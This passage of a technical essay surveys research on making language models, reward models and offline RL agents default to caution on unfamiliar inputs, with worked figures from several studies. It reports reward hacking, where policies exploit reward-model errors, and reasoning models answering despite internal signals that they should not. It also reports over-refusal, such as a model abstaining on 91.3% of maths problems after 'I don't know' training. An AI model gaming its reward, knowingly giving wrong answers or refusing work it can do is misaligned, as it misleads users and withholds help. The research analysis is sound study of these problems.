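| 10 | 0.92 | 0.42 | Answer |
| 50 | above 0.9999 | 0.69 | Answer |

A falling curve isn't enough, because the distance can level off before the action changes, as it probably would for the CIFAR-10 classifier whose confidence on noise averaged 0.825. The designer should look at individual predictions as well as the average. Repeating the test on several training runs is also worthwhile, since one of Rocha and colleagues' 15 GELU networks behaved differently from the rest.

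The check should include some shifts that were absent from training. When Hendrycks and colleagues used pictures distorted with noise as training outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern. It would have passed a check that used the same noise, even though it had become no better at detecting other kinds of outlier.

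## Teaching a language model to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions

The image classifiers described so far learned everything from one training set, so their OCS is an average over all the labels in that set. A language model trains in two stages. During *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and picks up most of its factual knowledge. During *fine-tuning*, it trains on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with answers, that show how it should respond. The model has already learned many of those answers in pretraining, so its default response to unfamiliar questions comes from the fine-tuning examples whose answers it had not learned.

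Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about where Mozart was born, with the answer "Salzburg", and one about where an obscure sculptor was born, with the answer "Utrecht". The model already linked Mozart to Salzburg during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to give that answer. It learned no such link between the sculptor and Utrecht. The model could memorise "Utrecht", but it can reduce the loss more easily by learning to answer such questions with the name of a town. If a user then asks about another sculptor the model doesn't know, it names a town, almost certainly the wrong one.

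Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this kind of response a *blind guess*. It is the input-independent response that does best on average over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ contains the examples that need knowledge the pretrained model lacks, $P$ is a probability distribution over responses, and $s_i$ is either a target answer or a rule for giving rewards. This is the same calculation as for the OCS, except that the sum includes only the unfamiliar examples, because the model can predict the answers to the familiar ones from the questions.

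The hypothesis is that a model learns the blind guess during fine-tuning and defaults to it on unfamiliar questions. If so, a designer can change the default by changing only the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. If all of them have the answer "I don't know", that answer would become the blind guess, no matter how many familiar examples have other answers.

### Finding out what the model knows

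Nobody can tell from a question alone whether a particular model can answer it correctly, so the designer has to test the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. Kang and Wallace's team did this with *few-shot prompting*, which puts a few solved questions from the same task before the new one.

They used two standard question sets, MMLU and TriviaQA. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They recorded the probability $p$ that the model gave to the right letter and counted a question as unfamiliar if $-\log p$ was above 0.36, meaning $p$ was below about 0.70. TriviaQA questions have short free-form answers. For these, they sampled 12 answers per question and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong.

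Other researchers used different criteria for what a model doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different sets of solved examples, and classed a fact as unknown only if every answer was wrong. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, required all 256 answers to be wrong. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked each question only once and checked the answer.

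Testing a model once on each question takes little compute, but it is an unreliable way to find out what the model has learned if the questions are multiple-choice. A model that has learned 40% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options gets 55% right, so more than a quarter of its correct answers are lucky guesses. *R-Tuning* also describes a variant that doesn't need the correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question and treats the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain.

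Choosing a cut-off has the same effect as setting a penalty $c$ for wrong answers. If the designer assigns the label "I don't know" to every question that the model gets right less than a fraction $h$ of the time, the model learns to answer only above that level, which is the best policy when $c = h/(1-h)$.

| Study | Questions classed as unfamiliar | Matching error cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, MMLU | Right answer has a probability below 0.70 | 2.3 |
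| Kang and colleagues, TriviaQA | More than 6 of 12 answers wrong | About 1 |
| Gekhman and colleagues | All 170 answers wrong | Close to 0 |
| Wei and colleagues | All 256 answers wrong | Close to 0 |

By this reasoning, if an application's penalty for a wrong answer is 4, its designer should relabel as "I don't know" every question that the model answers correctly fewer than 10 times out of 12.

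However, relabelling all the facts that a model gets right only some of the time as "I don't know" would lose a benefit of training on them. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned one model only on facts that it reliably knew and another on these half-known facts. On new half-known questions, the first model scored 60.1% and the second 69.9%, and they did about equally well on well-known facts. Training on half-known facts apparently teaches a model to retrieve what it half knows.

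### Experiments with different labels

Kang and Wallace's team tested the blind guess on Llama 2 7B, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. For MMLU, they built two fine-tuning sets, each with half familiar and half unfamiliar questions. In the first, the answers to both kinds of question were split evenly among A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

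On familiar test questions, both models gave the highest probability to the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. An OCS computed from all the labels in the second set would have been 37.5% for B, which made up a quarter of the familiar answers and half of the unfamiliar ones, and 12.5% for A. This supports the idea that the default comes from the unfamiliar examples alone, although the researchers report the results as curves without exact figures.

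For TriviaQA, they compared three sets of labels:

- Every question had its true answer.
- Familiar questions had their true answers, and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know".
- The same number of questions had "I don't know", but at random.

As questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third gave that response about equally often on all questions, whether or not it could answer them correctly.

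The third model, trained on the random labels, controls for the possibility that the second model became more likely to say "I don't know" simply because it had seen the phrase many times. The third model had seen the phrase just as often, and an OCS computed from all the labels would give the phrase the same probability in both cases. The only difference was which questions the phrase was paired with. To behave as it did, the second model must have had some internal signal of whether it knew an answer, which fine-tuning could connect to the phrase.

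Suppose 40% of the questions in a dataset are unfamiliar. With random labels, nothing in a question predicts whether its label is "I don't know", so the best the model can do is give that phrase a 40% probability every time. It then refuses 40% of the questions it could have answered and attempts 60% of those it can't.

This is a practical problem for anyone who collects training data from people. If annotators write "I don't know" when they don't know the answer, and their gaps have little to do with the model's, the labels are close to random relative to what the model has learned.

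The experiments were limited to one pretrained model, fine-tuned by training small add-on matrices instead of updating all its weights. The test questions came from the same collections as the fine-tuning questions, so they were unfamiliar in content but not in style. Kang and colleagues note that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar.

### Experiments with different rewards

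In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The blind guess is then the response with the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in the other. For MMLU, they added a fifth option, E, for abstaining.

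A model with no idea of the answer has a one-in-four chance on MMLU, so a guess earns

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

This is better than −3 but worse than 0, so the model should guess if the reward for abstaining is −3 and abstain if it is 0. On TriviaQA, a blind guess is hardly ever right. If it has a 1% chance of being right, its expected reward is −2.95, so guessing is still slightly better than abstaining when the reward for abstaining is −3.

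The models behaved as expected. Both mostly answered familiar questions correctly. As questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more randomly, while the other abstained more often.

Between these extremes, an answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ on average. If abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only when $p$ is above 60%. With a penalty for abstaining below 1.75, the model should still abstain rather than guess blindly on MMLU, but it should answer more of the questions it half knows. At a penalty of 1.5, for example, it should answer whenever its confidence is above 30%.

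Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, so it can't reinforce abstaining in a model that never abstains. Kang and colleagues therefore started from models that had already learned to abstain 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% on TriviaQA.

### The procedure and its cost

For short factual questions, the procedure is as follows:

1. Score each fine-tuning question by asking the pretrained model several times, with a few solved examples in front.
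2. Split the questions into familiar and unfamiliar, with a cut-off that suits the error cost.
3. Replace the answers to the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". For reinforcement learning, set a reward for abstaining that is higher than a blind guess earns, and make sure that the model abstains some of the time to begin with.
4. Fine-tune the model.
5. Score a separate set of test questions in the same way, group them by unfamiliarity, and record the share of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each group.

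The last step shows whether the model says "I don't know" mainly on unfamiliar questions. The overall abstention rate can't show this, because a well-trained model and one trained on random labels could both abstain on 40% of questions.

*R-Tuning* uses a gentler version of the third step. It keeps the true answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, so the fine-tuned model gives both an answer and a degree of confidence, and a designer can choose the threshold later. Models trained this way usually ranked right answers ahead of wrong ones better than models given ordinary fine-tuning, but not always. On held-out topics from ParaRel, a set of factual questions, average precision rose from 64.1 to 77.3 for a 13-billion-parameter model but fell from 78.1 to 74.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

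The main cost is that the model refuses some questions it could have answered. Gekhman and colleagues measured this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and a dataset in which half of the facts were unknown to it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. After they relabelled the unknown facts, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of the whole test set, the results are:

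| Labels for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Relabelling reduced right answers by 6.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 34.6 points. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

### What newer reinforcement learning adds

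Llama 2 is old, and newer models might respond differently to these rewards. Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on newer models with the TruthRL rewards of 1, 0 and −1. They trained the models on one question set, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. The table gives their average results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to retrieved documents. The abstention rates follow by subtraction.

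| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised, true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Supervised, "I don't know" on unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Rewards, abstaining earns −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Rewards, abstaining earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

When abstaining scored the same as an error, the model stopped abstaining, as Kang and colleagues' calculation predicts. The two models that learned to abstain did so on nearly the same share of questions, but the one trained with rewards was right on 31.0% of all questions and the one trained on relabelled data on 19.9%. The relabelled model was too cautious on some questions, but it also gave wrong answers to a third of the questions, so it often abstained on the wrong ones.

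The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. In a group of two, if one response abstains (reward 0) and the other is wrong (reward −1), abstaining is above average and becomes more likely. If abstaining also earned −1, the two would tie and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

Under Wei and colleagues' formula, a group discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, although they describe every group with at least one right answer as doing so. For example, one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention average −0.25, so abstaining, which scores 0, is still above average. Requiring more right answers than wrong ones is appropriate, since the break-even confidence for these rewards is 50%.

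They also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for saying "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1, so the second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

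An explicit reward for abstaining on questions the model had failed 256 times lowered the score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suggest that the record of failures, made before training, went out of date as the model learned. The simple reward doesn't have this problem because it depends on the model's performance at the time.

Supervised training on CRAG with "I don't know" labels also made the model refuse unrelated questions. The original model solved 83.0% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but after this training it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The model trained on true answers alone also solved only 16.3%, so the narrow training had probably damaged the model's mathematical ability as well as making it cautious. The model trained with rewards solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. Anyone who adds "I don't know" examples to the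 training of a general-purpose assistant should therefore test the assistant on unrelated tasks.

### When the model memorises the unfamiliar answers

The argument for the blind guess assumes that a model can't easily learn the unfamiliar answers one by one, which is true only early in training. Gekhman and colleagues found that PaLM 2-S learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones but had memorised them all after 50 passes through the data.

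Memorising unknown facts also made the model worse at questions it used to get right. Its accuracy on the test set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, to 38.8% after 50. In a more extreme test, where the model was fine-tuned only on unknown facts, its accuracy on well-known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end. When "I don't know" replaced the unknown answers in the training data, accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% with longer training.

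Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue for a different cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect on newer models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

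They then taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the identifiers never reduced it by more than 4. If a general habit of guessing were the cause, the identifiers should have caused a similar drop. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

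This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out the blind guess. A model can easily distinguish a random identifier from a city name, so it could learn to guess about identifiers without changing its other answers. The experiment also tested only facts the model already knew, whereas the blind guess concerns facts it never knew.

Kaplan and colleagues describe two useful ways to limit how many known facts a model loses when it is trained on new ones. *Self-distillation* adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. It reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. Updating only the attention layers, the parts that pass information between words, prevented almost all learning of new facts and kept accuracy on the known ones at 93.1%. A designer who wants to teach a style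 of answering without new facts could combine attention-only updates with "I don't know" labels, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Why models still guess

Many models still guess, even though a few labels or a different reward can teach a model to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this on the way the field grades models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", so developers who optimise for such scores end up with models that guess. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair response with invented details.

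"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and penalizing errors by $t/(1-t)$. By Chow's rule, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above $t$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but the formula gives 3.) Because the target is part of the question, one model could use a low target in a quiz and a high one in a clinic. A fixed "I don't know" label can't do this, since it builds a single cut-off into the model.

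*AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a factual benchmark that penalises wrong answers. At its launch in November 2025, only three leading models scored above 0. Grok 4 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the highest accuracy, 39% each, with "hallucination rates" of 64% and 81%. These rates seem to be the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right, since they can't be shares of all questions when 39% and 81% add up to more than 100%. On that reading, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all questions and abstained on 12%, while Grok 4 was wrong on 39% and abstained on 22%. The two would have tied if graded on accuracy alone. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are better evidence about grading than about current models.

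Some questions can't be answered because they have a false premise, lack necessary details or ask about something nobody knows. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included such questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such models are trained on. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) also reports weaker abstention in reasoning models.

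Training on unfamiliar facts may not help much with questions that leave out information needed to answer them. A problem about a train whose speed is missing involves only things the model has seen many times. To make abstaining the default on such questions, the designer would probably need to include them in the training data and reward the model for declining to answer.

### Signals of familiarity inside the model

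The experiment with random labels implies that a model has some internal sign of what it knows. Interpretability researchers have looked for this sign directly. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) describes directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a person, film or other entity. Changing the activations along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about ones it didn't. The researchers found the directions in the pretrained model, before it was fine-tuned for chat. Fine-tuning apparently connected refusal to this existing signal, which is what the second TriviaQA model would have needed.

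Anthropic reported a related mechanism in 2025, after tracing the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks the model a question, a "can't answer" response is on by default, and features that respond to known entities switch it off. This is close to a built-in safe default, and it depends only on the absence of familiar features, as in Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis.

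A model that refuses by default, and answers only when it recognises a name, can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Suppose a user asks for the title of a well-known scientist's first paper. The model recognises the name, which switches off the refusal. But it has no memory of the paper, so it invents a title that suits the scientist's field and presents it as fact. If the scientist had been unknown, the model would have refused to answer.

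A model's internal representation of a name it has never seen may still resemble that of a familiar name. Before any fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues compared the model's representations of their invented places with those of real cities. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.71 for the realistic names and 0.45 for the random identifiers. A made-up town with a plausible name is therefore a harder test of whether the model will say "I don't know" than a string of random characters.

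In other cases, a model answers despite having an internal signal that it shouldn't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports this in reasoning models given unsolvable problems. The two faults need different fixes. If the model mistakes an unfamiliar question for a familiar one, more "I don't know" labels on obscure names won't correct it, and the training data should include obscure questions about famous people and places. If the internal signal is correct but the model answers anyway, changing the labels or the reward is more promising.

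## Reward and value models that guess low when unsure

When a question has one short answer, a designer can reward a language model by comparing its response with an answer key. But a biography may contain dozens of claims, and checking them all for every response during training is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict the reward from the prompt and response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the *policy*, the model that writes the responses, to raise the predicted reward. The reward model won't be able to judge every claim, so it also needs a safe default, which is a low score.

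### Why overestimates do more damage

Suppose a biography earns 2 points for every true fact and loses 3 for every false one. One draft about an obscure painter contains three true facts. A second draft adds the false claim that she was born in Lyon, and the reward model scores that claim as true.

| Draft | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three true facts | 6 | 6 |
| The same facts and "born in Lyon" | 3 | 8 |

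Training makes the second draft more likely, and may also make the policy more likely to add a birthplace when it hasn't learned the correct one. If the painter was born in Lyon but the reward model scored the claim as false, the policy would learn to leave it out and miss 2 points.

Losing 3 points is only slightly worse than missing out on 2. The search for high scores makes a bigger difference. Suppose the policy could name any of 100 towns, one of them right, and the reward model has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each town. The chance that it rejects the right town is 5%, but the chance that it accepts at least one of the 99 wrong ones is $1 - 0.95^{99}$, or about 99.4%. Reinforcement learning samples many responses, so it is likely to find such a mistake.

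This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which the predicted reward rises without a real improvement. It still happens with recent models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on the reward model alone kept raising the predicted reward, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined.

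### Learning from the base model's own mistakes

Kang and colleagues' 2024 work on unfamiliar questions also tested what reward models predict when they can't judge a response. They trained reward models on MMLU and TriviaQA to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In both versions of the training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in the first version and all wrong in the second. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the answers were correct. Reward models therefore also fall back on a blind guess, and a designer can lower that guess by giving unfamiliar training examples low labels.

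For long responses, they propose a *conservative reward model*, which gets those low labels as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model to do the task, or prompt it with a few examples.
2. Generate responses to a set of training prompts with this model.
3. Label the responses with their true rewards.
4. Train the reward model on them, starting from the same pretrained model.

The method relies on the two models lacking the same information. If the model learned nothing about a painter in pretraining, it invents most of her biography in step 2, and the invented claims get low labels in step 3. The reward model starts from the same pretrained model, so it can't check those claims. It can still reduce its training loss by predicting low rewards for claims it can't check.

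This link would not hold if the responses came from a model with more factual knowledge than the reward model. If 80% of the claims that the reward model can't check are true, its best constant prediction is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1$ point per claim, so the policy increases its predicted reward by adding more of them. If only 20% are true, the prediction is −2. A small reward model trained on the responses of a much larger policy could have this problem, because many of the policy's claims would be true but the reward model couldn't check them.

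Kang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B on biographies and on plots of books and films. An automatic fact-checker, FActScore, labelled 10,000 responses for each reward model. The standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5's responses to the same prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, it greatly overestimated the rewards, but the conservative model did not. The table gives the average share of true facts in the policies' responses. It also gives the average reward per fact that this share implies if all responses contain the same number of facts.

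| Training | True facts, biographies | Points per fact | True facts, plots | Points per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | −0.65 | 0.45 | −0.75 |
| Standard reward model | 0.53 | −0.35 | 0.54 | −0.30 |
| Conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

An empty response would score 0, so by this estimate only the policy trained with the conservative reward model did better than writing nothing. The policy trained with the other reward model gave about as many true facts but far more false ones. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised model invented a setting, the "fictional town of Eastport". The conservative policy wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

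The comparison is confounded because the two sets of training responses differed in both source and labels. The policies started from Llama 2, so Llama's own samples were closer in style and typical errors to the responses the reward model scored, which may explain part of the improvement. A better control would keep Llama's responses but remove enough false unfamiliar claims that most of the remaining unfamiliar claims were true. If a reward model trained on those responses also overestimated rewards, the labels would be responsible. The MMLU and TriviaQA experiment isolates the effect of the labels, but it measured only the reward models' predictions and did not train a policy on them.

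The designer also collects these responses before reinforcement learning changes the policy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a policy gradually produces responses unlike the reward model's training data, which can make the reward model's scores easier to exploit. The survey recommends watching for responses with unusually high rewards but weak independent validation.

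### Reward models that learn from comparisons

Many reward models learn from people's choices between two responses, without a numerical score for either. If people preferred response $a_1$ to $a_2$ for prompt $x$, the usual loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a_1) - r(x,a_2))}}$$

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of $\log 2$, whatever that score was. Every constant is therefore equally good, and the designer can't use the OCS to set a low default. A bias added to the final score also cancels out, so its gradient is zero. If the signal from an unfamiliar response faded completely, its score would depend on an arbitrary constant, which could easily be higher than the scores of mediocre familiar responses.

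A designer can lower the scores of doubtful responses by adding another term to the loss. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method they call PET. They start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

$$V_r(\pi_{\text{best}}) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta L_D(r)$$

$V_r$ is the average score that the reward model $r$ gives to a policy's responses. The policy $\pi_{\text{best}}$ samples 64 responses and returns the one with the highest score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an ordinary fine-tuned model. The difference between their average scores measures how much higher the reward model scores its top-ranked responses than ordinary ones. $L_D$ is the loss on the human comparisons, which stops the reward model from lowering scores that the comparisons support.

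They trained policies based on Pythia 1B, a small language model, to write summaries. The usual safeguard against reward hacking is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the original model. The table shows how often a judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
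| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

PET prevented the collapse that occurred when the ordinary reward model was used without a KL penalty. However, its best result was only 0.6 percentage points above the ordinary model with the penalty, so on this task PET replaced the penalty without clearly improving the summaries. It did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for the ordinary method.

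A designer can also restrict the policy directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) discourages responses that the data don't support, and reports fewer out-of-distribution responses and less overestimation.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A separate detector can lower the score of an unfamiliar response after the reward model has scored it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applied this to *best-of-N* sampling, in which a system generates $N$ responses and returns the highest-scoring one. A larger $N$ makes it more likely that at least one response gets a high score by mistake.

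Their detector is a small network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. On an atypical response, it reproduces them less accurately. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and returns the response with the highest result. They trained the detector only on responses to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and used Llama 3.2 3B to generate the candidates. With $N = 512$, accuracy was:

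| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two question sets that the detector was not trained on, choosing the most typical response worked better than any method that used the reward model. Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and left out the required marker before the final answer. The penalty moved it to 996th place.

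Larger versions of the detector did better at their training task, reproducing the features with about half the error, but gave slightly lower final accuracy, apparently because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses too well.

Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining their scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

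$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, this is the mean score, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the mean minus a penalty for variance.

The variance formula can give far too low a score when the models' scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight models score a response 1 and two score it −1. The mean is 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the variance formula 0.24. With $\beta = 0.1$, they give −0.84 and −2.96, although no model scored the response below −1.

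Reversion may make disagreement among reward models a poor sign that a response is unfamiliar. Reward models trained on the same numerical labels have the same OCS, so if they all reverted fully, their predictions would match and the disagreement penalty would disappear. A single reward model trained with Gaussian negative log-likelihood could avoid this, because its predicted variance should rise as it reverts. For example, if the training rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and $\beta = 0.5$, full reversion would give a score of $0 - 4/1 = -4$.

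### The value of actions that nobody tried

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a system learns to act from a fixed log, such as a robot's recorded movements, and can't try anything new during training. Many methods learn a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

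where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum runs over every possible action in $s'$, including actions that the log doesn't contain.

Taking the maximum of several value estimates tends to select an overestimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. If this happens at every step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the accumulated overestimate is $0.9 \times 1.54 / (1 - 0.9) \approx 14$. A system that learns only from a fixed log can't correct this mistake by trying the chosen action.

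Reverting to a constant value on unfamiliar inputs wouldn't make the Q-function cautious. If a Q-function had to give the same value $q$ everywhere, training would settle where $q = \bar r + \gamma q$, so $q = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar r$ is the average recorded reward. With an average reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $q$ is 100. In a difficult situation where the best recorded action is worth 60, an untried action estimated at 100 would look better.

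Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that lowers the values of untried actions. For a situation $s$ in which the log contains action $a_{\text{log}}$, their main version minimises

$$\alpha\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{log}})\right] + \frac{1}{2}\left(Q(s,a_{\text{log}}) - \text{target}\right)^2$$

The last term is the usual training loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the recorded action has a value of 2, and two untried actions have values of 3 and 0. The penalty pushes the untried values down with strengths of $0.71\alpha$ and $0.04\alpha$, and pushes the recorded value up with a strength of $0.74\alpha$. The highest untried value therefore falls fastest, and the usual loss keeps the recorded value near its target.

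Kumar and colleagues compared conservative Q-learning (CQL) with behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, and with SAC, a standard method without CQL's penalty. The table gives scores on simulated robots, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Robot and log | SAC | Behaviour cloning | Best earlier offline method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
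| Walker, medium skill | 0.9 | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Ant in a large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |

SAC failed even with a log full of expert behaviour. CQL was no better than cloning on that log, but it did much better when the log mixed good and bad behaviour. According to the *Conservative Q-Learning* project page, CQL's value estimates were below the returns that the policies earned, as intended, while earlier methods tended to overestimate returns.

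Kumar and colleagues also prove that the policy's estimated value is at most its true value if $\alpha$ is large enough. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action has some probability in the recorded behaviour, so it doesn't cover actions that nobody took. But the penalty in the theorem grows as an action becomes rarer, as we would want for unfamiliar actions.

### What layer normalisation adds

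Overestimated values can also feed back into their own training targets. Suppose $Q$ is a single weight $w$ times a feature, which is 1 for the recorded action and 1.2 for the best action in the next situation. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, each round of training replaces $w$ with $1 + 0.99 \times 1.2\,w$. Starting from 0, $w$ reaches about 29,000 after 50 rounds. If the reward is at most 1 per step, no policy can earn a discounted total above 100. If both features were 1, $w$ would approach 100.

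Layer normalisation, which gives all feature vectors the same length, prevents this kind of growth. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) use it in a system that learns from both logged data and new experience. The estimated values could diverge on complex tasks without layer normalisation, and adding it stopped the divergence and improved performance. They argue that it limits every value to the length of the last layer's weight vector, but the standard form of layer normalisation gives a limit $\sqrt{d}$ times as large, where $d$ is the number of features.

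Unlike CQL, layer normalisation doesn't push the estimated values of untried actions below those of recorded ones. Ball and colleagues consider this an advantage because their system can try a promising action and correct its value if the result is poor. A system that learns only from a log can't try actions, so it has more need of a low default.

### Good outputs that the system never learns

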